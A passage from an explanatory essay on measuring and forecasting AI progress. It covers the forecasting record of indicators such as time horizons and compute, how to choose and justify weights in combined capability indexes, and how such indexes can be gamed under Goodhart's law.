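|---|---|
| Compute | Its growth follows from the economics of hardware |
| Capital investment | Investors risk their own money on informed bets |
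| Relationship between compute and model performance | It has been regular so far |
| Time horizons | They track how long a task AI agents can complete alone |
| Scores on private benchmarks | Developers cannot easily train for them |
| Researchers' accounts of AI's help | They can reveal changes that tests miss |
| Share of AI research that AI does | It is the most relevant early sign of rapid gains |

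Early resource indicators have a mixed record of predicting dates. Moravec forecast the price of computation well, but Cotra's much later date for transformative AI came largely from underestimating algorithmic progress.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments agree in advance on results that would make them revise plans that assume human-level AI is far away. Two examples are AI that completes several-week software projects on its own and AI that does more than half of AI research.

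Such a threshold works better as a reason to review policy than as an automatic trigger for it. AI agents have already completed projects of that length, such as a web browser, but only from very precise specifications, so officials could reasonably disagree about whether the first condition has been met. Automatic restrictions would also give developers a reason to avoid formally reaching the threshold, for example by splitting a long project into short ones.

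### Few tests, and none near human level

The forecasts checked so far cover only a few years and mostly the same few companies. They are not independent, because one change can affect them all. For instance, reasoning training raised both benchmark scores and time horizons, so a forecaster who underestimated its effect would have been wrong about both. Sarma and colleagues name the shortage of forecasts with known outcomes as one of the field's main weaknesses.

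A trend can also continue for reasons that will not last. Fithian finds that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Yet in METR's corrected data, the horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 Turbo to 39 minutes for OpenAI's o1 and then to 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, doubling about every four months in both periods. If Fithian is right, AI improved faster in the second period, and the doubling time stayed constant only because the tasks got harder at about the same time.

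Past growth cannot show where a trend will bend, either. METR uses an exponential curve because it fitted the results from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. But the early part of an S-shaped curve looks almost the same as an exponential, and tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of its ceiling. The trend could also bend upward if AI does more of the research, as the AI Futures Project expects.

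Newsroom America points out that reinforcement learning is hard to apply to work where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, such as choosing a new research direction. If the last obstacles to human-level AI are of this kind, scores on coding tasks could keep rising as predicted while those obstacles remain.

Forecasters seem to find AI performance on long, open-ended projects more informative than performance on shorter tasks. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters estimated the chance that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters. When they assumed that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the medians became 20.5% and 18%.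 Better-than-human results on day-long research tasks would have given them little new information, since many already expected AI to achieve them by 2027.

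## How to justify the weights in a combined index

A good forecasting record is a reason to trust an indicator, but it does not show how much weight the indicator should get in a combined index. In the opening example of two imaginary years, the choice of weights alone decided which year had faster progress. People who build indexes justify their weights in several ways, most of which suit only particular purposes. In every case, they must first choose the units and the rule for combining the indicators, because a weight has no meaning without both.

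### Units and rules

Suppose company A spends $4 billion a year on AI and its best model has a time horizon of 2 hours. Company B spends $2 billion a year, and its best model has a time horizon of 5 hours. An index gives a weight of one half each to spending in billions of dollars and time horizon in hours.

| | Company A | Company B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, horizon in hours | 3.00 | 3.50 | B |
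| Weighted sum, horizon in eight-hour days | 2.13 | 1.31 | A |
| Geometric mean, horizon in hours | 2.83 | 3.16 | B |
| Geometric mean, horizon in eight-hour days | 1.00 | 1.12 | B |

Changing the unit reverses the companies' ranking under the weighted sum, even though the companies are the same. An extra hour of horizon counts as much as $1 billion of spending when the horizon is measured in hours, but it takes eight extra hours to count as much when the horizon is measured in days. A weight in a sum is therefore an exchange rate between two units, so changing a unit requires changing the weight to match.

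A weighted geometric mean avoids this problem. It raises each indicator to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

*G* = *x*₁^*w*₁ × *x*₂^*w*₂ × … × *x*ₙ^*w*ₙ,

where the weights add up to 1. Switching from hours to days divides every company's horizon by 8 and every company's *G* by √8, so the order stays the same. The OECD handbook cites a proof by Ebert and Welsch that, for positive indicators on separate ratio scales, only geometric rules of this kind give meaningful results. The logarithm of *G* is a weighted sum of orders of magnitude, which is how the two-year example combined its growth rates. The weights then have a clear meaning. If spending has twice the weight of algorithmic efficiency, a 1% fall in spending cancels a 2% rise in efficiency.

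The geometric mean does not work for a scale with an arbitrary zero. Suppose one model has an ECI of 150 and completes 10 tasks an hour, while another has an ECI of 130 and completes 12. With equal weights, the second model has the higher geometric mean, 39.5 to 38.7. If Epoch AI had set its two reference models at 30 and 50 instead of 130 and 150, every ECI would be 100 lower, and the first model would lead by 22.4 to 19.0.

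As Fourati found with GPT-5's memory score, a single zero makes the whole geometric mean zero. Giving that indicator a small weight does not help. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) uses a geometric mean to combine ten abilities of AI agents, with weights of 0.5 for controlling a robot, 1.5 for improving itself and 1 for everything else. An agent that exists only as software would score zero overall because it cannot control a robot, so Chojecki reduces the weight on robot control to zero for such agents.

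Authors who want to add unlike quantities usually normalise them first, which means converting them to a common scale. One popular method, min-max, sets the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1:

normalised value = (*x* − minimum)/(maximum − minimum).

The choice of normalisation method also affects the weights. If three models have 1, 4 and 10 units of training compute, min-max scaling gives them values of 0, 0.33 and 1. When a model with 100 units is added, those values become 0, 0.03 and 0.09, so the difference between the first two counts for only an eleventh as much as before. This is a serious drawback for an indicator that grows fivefold a year. Z-scores, which subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation, also change when new models are added. Ranks are not distorted by extreme values, but they discard the size of every gap.

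A constant in a formula can act as a weight. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index of AI models, and one of its tests gives each model an Elo rating, a type of score from chess. Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*, subtracts 500 from this rating and divides by 2,000 before combining it with the other scores. A lead of 100 Elo points then becomes 0.05. Dividing by 1,000 instead would make the same lead count twice as much without changing the test's stated weight.

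The rule of combination can matter more than the weights. The main example in the OECD handbook is the Technology Achievement Index, which combines eight indicators, such as patents and years of schooling, for 23 countries. With equal weights, South Korea ranks 5th if the indicators are added and 16th if they are combined by geometric mean, which penalises its low figures for royalties and the internet. Its rank varies only between 2nd and 6th across five different sets of weights.

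Another rule in the handbook compares countries in pairs. For each pair, it adds up the weights of the indicators on which one country beats the other and ignores the size of the lead. This rule uses only the order of the scores, so it would suit capability scores whose steps may be unequal. With equal weights, however, it would make year 1 the faster year in the opening example, because year 1 leads on two of the three indicators. The results can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

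### Counting the same thing twice

Training compute equals spending multiplied by price-performance, so an index that includes both spending and training compute counts spending twice. Suppose someone replaces price-performance in the two-year example with training compute, which grew by 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.55 orders of magnitude in year 1 and 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40 in year 2. With equal weights on spending, training compute and algorithmic efficiency, the index is

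year 1: (0.40 + 0.55 + 0.30)/3 = 0.417,

year 2: (0.30 + 0.40 + 0.50)/3 = 0.400.

Year 1 is now ahead. Although the weights look equal, spending has half the total influence, and price-performance and algorithms have a quarter each. These are the same unequal weights that put year 1 ahead in the opening example.

Index builders often check for double counting by looking for highly correlated indicators, then drop one or reduce its weight. The OECD handbook warns that correlation alone does not prove double counting. In a 2003 index of how ready businesses were for the internet, the share of firms that used the internet and the share that had a website had a correlation of 0.88, yet the two could measure different things. Correlation is even less useful for AI, because almost every indicator rises each year, so even indicators that measure different things tend to be correlated.

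A better test is whether one indicator already contains another by definition. *Beyond headcount and human capital* (Shin, 2026) applies this test to a measure of countries' productive capacity. The measure combines a World Bank index of human capital with an IMF index of readiness for AI. Because the IMF index has its own human-capital component, Shin removes that component first.

### Equal weights

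According to the OECD handbook, most combined indexes use equal weights. Equal weights make most sense when nobody has good evidence that one indicator matters more than another. They are easy to check, and an author cannot adjust them to favour a particular company. The psychologist Robyn Dawes also showed in 1979 that equal weights on standardised indicators predicted outcomes such as graduate students' grades better than experts' overall judgments did.

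Small departures from equal weights often make little difference. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) scores how prepared countries are for the possibility of sentient AI, using six categories weighted at 15% or 20% each. Equal weights would change a country's score by at most 6.7 points out of 100.

The effect of equal weights depends on which indicators the author includes and how the author groups them. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives 25% each to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category. In Raschka's breakdown from November 2026, coding consists of two tests and the general category of three scores. One coding test, FrontierCode, counts for 15% of the whole index, while a score for avoiding made-up answers counts for 5%. Artificial Analysis also tests visual reasoning, speech and performance in many languages, but reports those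 results separately, which gives them zero weight in the index. Someone could defend each of these choices, but giving the four categories equal weight does not justify them.

### Expert judgment

Experts can take account of things the data do not yet show, such as how much a new training method is likely to matter. In a budget allocation, each expert divides 100 points among the indicators, and the index uses the averages. The OECD handbook recommends this for at most 10 to 12 indicators, because people find it hard to compare more at once. Suppose three experts do this for the two-year example:

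| | Price-performance | Spending | Algorithms | Faster year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 25 | 60 | 15 | Year 1 |
| Expert 2 | 10 | 60 | 30 | Year 1 |
| Expert 3 | 20 | 20 | 60 | Year 2 |
| Average | 18.3 | 46.7 | 35 | Year 2 |

Progress was faster in year 1 according to the weights chosen by two of the three experts, but faster in year 2 according to the average weights. Readers who see only the averaged result would not know this.

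The handbook warns that experts sometimes give more points to urgent problems than to the most important ones. Experts also tend to think of a weight as a measure of importance, but in most indexes it is an exchange rate between components. A better question for them is how large a gain in algorithmic efficiency would make up for a 10% fall in spending. In conjoint analysis, a similar technique from market research, people choose between whole scenarios and the weights are worked out from their choices.

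In the analytic hierarchy process, experts compare two indicators at a time on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9. Eight indicators need 28 comparisons, which is slow, but the extra answers reveal contradictions, such as an expert rating compute above data, data above staff and staff above compute. Checking for contradictions cannot correct a one-sided panel, because chip designers and algorithm researchers may each answer consistently and still disagree about which of their fields matters more.

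*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Parli, Etchemendy and colleagues, 2024) ranks 36 countries using a panel of experts' weights for 42 indicators in 8 groups. Stanford HAI's website for the rankings, the *Global Vibrancy Tool*, lets visitors change the weights. This is a good way to use expert judgment, because people who disagree with the panel can see whether their own weights would change the rankings.

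### Statistical weights

Statistical methods derive the weights from patterns in the data. Principal components analysis finds the weighted combination of standardised indicators that varies the most. Suppose spending and training compute have a correlation of 0.9, and each has a correlation of 0.2 with algorithmic efficiency. The first principal component then gives spending and compute about 41.5% of the weight each and algorithmic efficiency 17%. Spending and compute get large weights because they move together, so the method makes double counting worse. The OECD handbook describes a fuller version that reduces this problem by sorting correlated indicators into groups and weighting the groups.

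Neither version of principal component weighting measures importance. A rare breakthrough could transform AI and still get little weight, because it would correlate weakly with inputs that grow steadily. Principal components are more useful for finding out how many different things a long list of indicators measures.

Item response theory is better suited to test scores, especially when many are missing. The ECI has no published list of weights, but the fitting process creates them. If the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes stay fixed, a small change in a model's score *p* moves its estimated capability in proportion to

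α*p*(1 − *p*),

where α is the benchmark's slope. With a slope of 1, this is 0.25 for a score of 50% and 0.0475 for a score of 95%. A one-point change in the first score therefore affects the estimate about five times as much as a one-point change in the second. Benchmarks lose influence automatically as models approach the maximum.

The weights also differ from model to model, because the ECI can use only the results available for each model. In Vyas's data in *LLM Benchmarks*, models have results on 4 to 21 of the index's 37 benchmarks, with a median of 8. Two models' scores can therefore come mostly from different tests.

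Weighting benchmarks by slope is a reasonable way to rank models, but not to measure how close they are to human level. A steep slope gives a benchmark more influence whether or not its tasks matter. If every model scored close to zero on a test of long-term memory, the test would have almost no effect on the index, even if memory were the main ability that AI still lacked.

### Elasticities

A model of production can supply weights with a definite meaning. If output is proportional to *x*₁^*e*₁ × *x*₂^*e*₂, the elasticities *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the natural weights. The elasticities in effective compute all equal 1, so effective compute grew faster in year 2 of the example (0.90 orders of magnitude) than in year 1 (0.85).

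The weights are accurate only if the model is. If algorithmic efficiency had an elasticity of *e* instead of 1, the ranking of the two years could change. Year 2 gained 0.20 more than year 1 in algorithms but 0.15 less in the other two indicators together, so year 2 would be faster only if 0.20*e* were greater than 0.15, or *e* greater than 0.75. Estimates of elasticities in AI research are uncertain enough for a difference of this size to matter, and the true values may change as developers train larger models. An elasticity also applies to only one output, so the weights that best explain growth in effective compute may be quite wrong for revenue or employment.

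### Weights fitted to past outcomes

Regression finds the weights that would have best predicted a past outcome. This is the obvious choice for forecasting, since later results can show whether the weights work. But people first have to agree on which outcome to predict. Nobody can fit weights to the arrival of human-level AI, because it has not happened, so researchers have to use a substitute, such as next year's test scores or the share of freelance projects that AI can complete. Weights that predict one substitute well may not work for another.

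The method also fails when every series rises steadily. Suppose training compute has grown by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, algorithmic efficiency by 0.5, and a capability score by 14 points. Many sets of weights fit this history perfectly:

| Points per order of magnitude of compute | Points per order of magnitude of efficiency | Past growth | Forecast if compute growth halves |
|---|---|---|---|
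| 20 | 0 | 14 points a year | 7 points a year |
| 10 | 14 | 14 points a year | 10.5 points a year |
| 0 | 28 | 14 points a year | 14 points a year |

Ten more years of the same growth would not help to choose between the possible sets of weights. The choice matters only when the growth pattern changes, which is when people most need a forecast. Real series are less regular, but with only a few years of data, small irregularities can greatly change the fitted weights.

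Researchers who compare countries have an advantage in justifying weights because countries vary. Shin checks the measure of productive capacity against the 2024 economic output of 144 countries. Adding technology and governance conditions from the AI readiness index raises the share of variation the measure explains from 84.9% to 88.2% and reduces the error when Shin predicts each country from the others. However, the data do not confirm one of the measure's main assumptions, that good technology and good governance are worth more together than separately. AI researchers could look for similar variety among developers, since some have relied on large budgets and others on efficient methods. Comparing these developers would teach researchers more than another year of data in which everything grew.

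### The preferences of a user

Weights are easiest to justify when they belong to one person with a decision to make. Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, describe progress in terms of what a system does for its user and what it costs. In the simplest case, the system's value to the user is

*U* = *B*(performance) − the sum of the costs of all the resources it uses,

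where *B* is the benefit. The resources include data, expert knowledge, computation, human oversight and time.

Suppose one model completes 90% of tasks at $1 per attempt, and another completes 80% at $0.10. If each success is worth *v* dollars to a customer, the first model is worth 0.9*v* − 1 per attempt and the second 0.8*v* − 0.1. The first is better if *v* is more than 9. A law firm and a student may therefore both be right to rank the models differently.

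This approach becomes more useful as the best models become more alike. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the gap between them is shrinking and that competition is moving toward cost, reliability and practical usefulness.

Martínez-Plumed and his co-authors also count costs over a system's whole life. Some early speech-recognition systems needed hours of extra training for each user, while later ones did not. If a more general system costs $1 million more to build but saves $10 per user, the savings cover the extra cost after 100,000 users. A benchmark that measures only accuracy would not measure this kind of progress.

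One user's preferences cannot determine what counts as progress for everyone. Automated telephone systems cut companies' labour costs partly by making customers spend more time on the phone, so a company and its customers would weight the results differently. Averaging their preferences is not neutral either. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions at once.

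### Which weights suit which purpose

| Purpose | Most suitable weights | What they require |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a model to use | The user's preferences | Known costs and a value for success |
| Ranking models with missing results | Item response theory | Tests that mostly reflect one common ability |
| Explaining growth in a particular output | Elasticities | A production model that evidence supports |
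| Forecasting a particular result | Weights fitted to past outcomes | Inputs that have varied separately, and checks on later data |
| Setting priorities for public policy | Judgment of experts and the public | Open disagreement about values |
| A first summary when little is known | Equal weights | A short list without overlaps |

An index that works for one purpose can fail for another. For example, a government that wants early warning of dangerous AI might give most of the weight to skill at attacking computer networks, but that skill would matter little to a company choosing a model for customer service.

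A general index of progress toward human-level AI is hard to place in this table because people want it to explain the past, predict the future and reflect what matters to them. No single set of weights is likely to do all three well.

### Doing without exact weights

If one year beats another on every indicator, the index will show faster progress in that year under any positive weights, provided the index always rises when an indicator does. This relationship is called dominance, and the years that no other year dominates form the Pareto front.

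Martínez-Plumed and colleagues compare versions of Google DeepMind's Go-playing program by strength, computation and how much they learned from human players. AlphaGo Zero dominates the first version, AlphaGo Fan, because it played better, needed less computation and used no human games. It does not dominate AlphaGo Lee, so the choice between those two depends on the weights. At least one other program dominated a later one, AlphaZero, but they still call AlphaZero a breakthrough because it could also play chess and shogi, a generality that their three indicators did not measure.

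Adding indicators makes dominance rarer. If two years differ at random on independent indicators, the chance that one year leads on every indicator is 25% with three indicators and 0.2% with ten.

Neither year dominates in the opening example. Year 2 is faster whenever

0.20*w*ₐ > 0.05*w*ₕ + 0.10*w*ₛ,

where *w*ₐ, *w*ₕ and *w*ₛ are the weights on algorithms, hardware price-performance and spending. All possible weightings form a triangle, with the full weight on one indicator at each corner. On the side between algorithms and hardware, year 2 wins if algorithms get more than a fifth of the weight, which covers four-fifths of that side. On the side between algorithms and spending, it wins if algorithms get more than a third, which covers two-thirds. The winning region is therefore a smaller triangle with 4/5 × 2/3 = 8/15 of the area, or about 53%.

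That figure is not the probability that year 2 was faster, because some weightings are more reasonable than others. Partial agreement can narrow the range a great deal. People may be unable to agree on exact weights but still agree on which indicator matters most:

| Indicator with the largest weight | Share of weightings in which year 2 is faster |
|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 100% |
| Price-performance | 37% |
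| Spending | 23% |

Anyone who thinks algorithms matter most can stop there, but others need to narrow the range of weights further. For example, if they agree that algorithms deserve less than a fifth of the weight, progress is faster in year 1 however they divide the rest.

Weights are only one source of uncertainty, and sensitivity analysis shows how much each source matters. In the OECD handbook's version, a computer recalculates the index many times with different weights, normalisation methods and rules of combination, sometimes leaving out an indicator. For each uncertain choice *X*, it then calculates

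*S* = *V*(*E*(*Y*|*X*))/*V*(*Y*).

*V*(*Y*) is the variance of the result *Y* over all the runs. *E*(*Y*|*X*) is the average result for a given value of *X*, so the top of the fraction measures how much that average varies with *X*. *S* is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if researchers fixed the value of *X*.

A small case can be worked out by hand. Suppose algorithms deserve a weight of either 25% or 50%, and price-performance and spending share the rest equally. Suppose also that estimates of algorithmic efficiency are poor, so year 2's true lead in algorithms is either 0.10 or 0.30 orders of magnitude instead of 0.20. Year 2's overall lead is then:

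| | Lead in algorithms is 0.10 | Lead in algorithms is 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms' weight is 25% | −0.031 | 0.019 |
| Algorithms' weight is 50% | 0.013 | 0.113 |

If the four cases are equally likely, the weight accounts for 43% of the variance, the measurement for 51%, and their interaction for the other 6%. Better measurements of algorithmic efficiency would therefore help slightly more than agreement on the weight. Published estimates of algorithmic progress differ more widely than the two values used here, so arguing about weights may often be the wrong priority.

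Such an analysis covers only the alternatives its author thinks of. Shin's results, for instance, hold under 27 different rules, but all 27 use much the same data.

When reasonable weights still give different answers, it is better to report a profile, as Google DeepMind's framework does for mental faculties. In the two-year example, the profile would list the three growth rates for each year. This is less convenient than a single number, and readers may apply careless weights of their own. But it keeps the measurements separate from the choice of weights, so someone who later learns more about the value of algorithms can reweight the same data.

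### When an index becomes a target

An index can also stop being useful because people try to raise it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The general version, Goodhart's law, is that people who aim for a high score find ways to get one without achieving what the score was meant to measure.

The weights in a combined index affect which abilities developers try to improve. Suppose a model scores 80 on coding and 20 on memory, and $1 million of training would add either 4 points in coding or 1 point in memory. With equal weights, the coding points raise the ordinary average by 2 and the memory point raises it by 0.5, so a developer who wants a higher average will choose coding. With an equally weighted geometric mean, either option raises the score from 40 to about 41. The geometric mean gives developers more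 reason to work on a model's weaknesses, although they can still train for the memory test without improving memory in general.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues write that when researchers pursue high benchmark scores, they build systems that are too specialised for the test and neglect whatever the test leaves out. In papers on programs that learned to play Atari games, researchers reported only data, computation and performance systematically. They mostly didn't report other resources, such as human effort.

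Weights fitted to past data are especially vulnerable to gaming. A coding test may get a large weight because models that did well on it also did well at real programming. If developers train for the test, that relationship weakens, but the weight stays the same until someone refits it. Weights based on elasticities are somewhat safer, since more computing power is useful in itself, but a government that wanted a high ranking could still buy chips and leave them idle.

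Besides keeping test questions private, index builders can vary test conditions. Chojecki proposes testing agents on unseen changes to the websites and software they use. To test a claim that an agent has improved itself, Chojecki would also undo the agent's change to itself and check that the gain disappears.

Another defence is to replace tests as models master them, but this makes scores harder to compare over time. *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis replaced three such tests in version 4.0 of its index. In June 2026, the company upgraded three tests, removed another and gave more weight to work by AI agents, and in August it changed the grading, which raised scores slightly (Artificial Analysis, 2026). GPT-5.2 led version 4.0 with 51 points, and Claude Opus 5 led the August version with 63. Some of that 12-point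 difference may come from changes to the index, so measuring the progress between the two models would require scoring both on the same version.

Publishing results for a range of weights also makes the index harder to game. A developer can tailor a model to one known set of weights, but a model has to do well on nearly everything the index measures to lead under every reasonable set.
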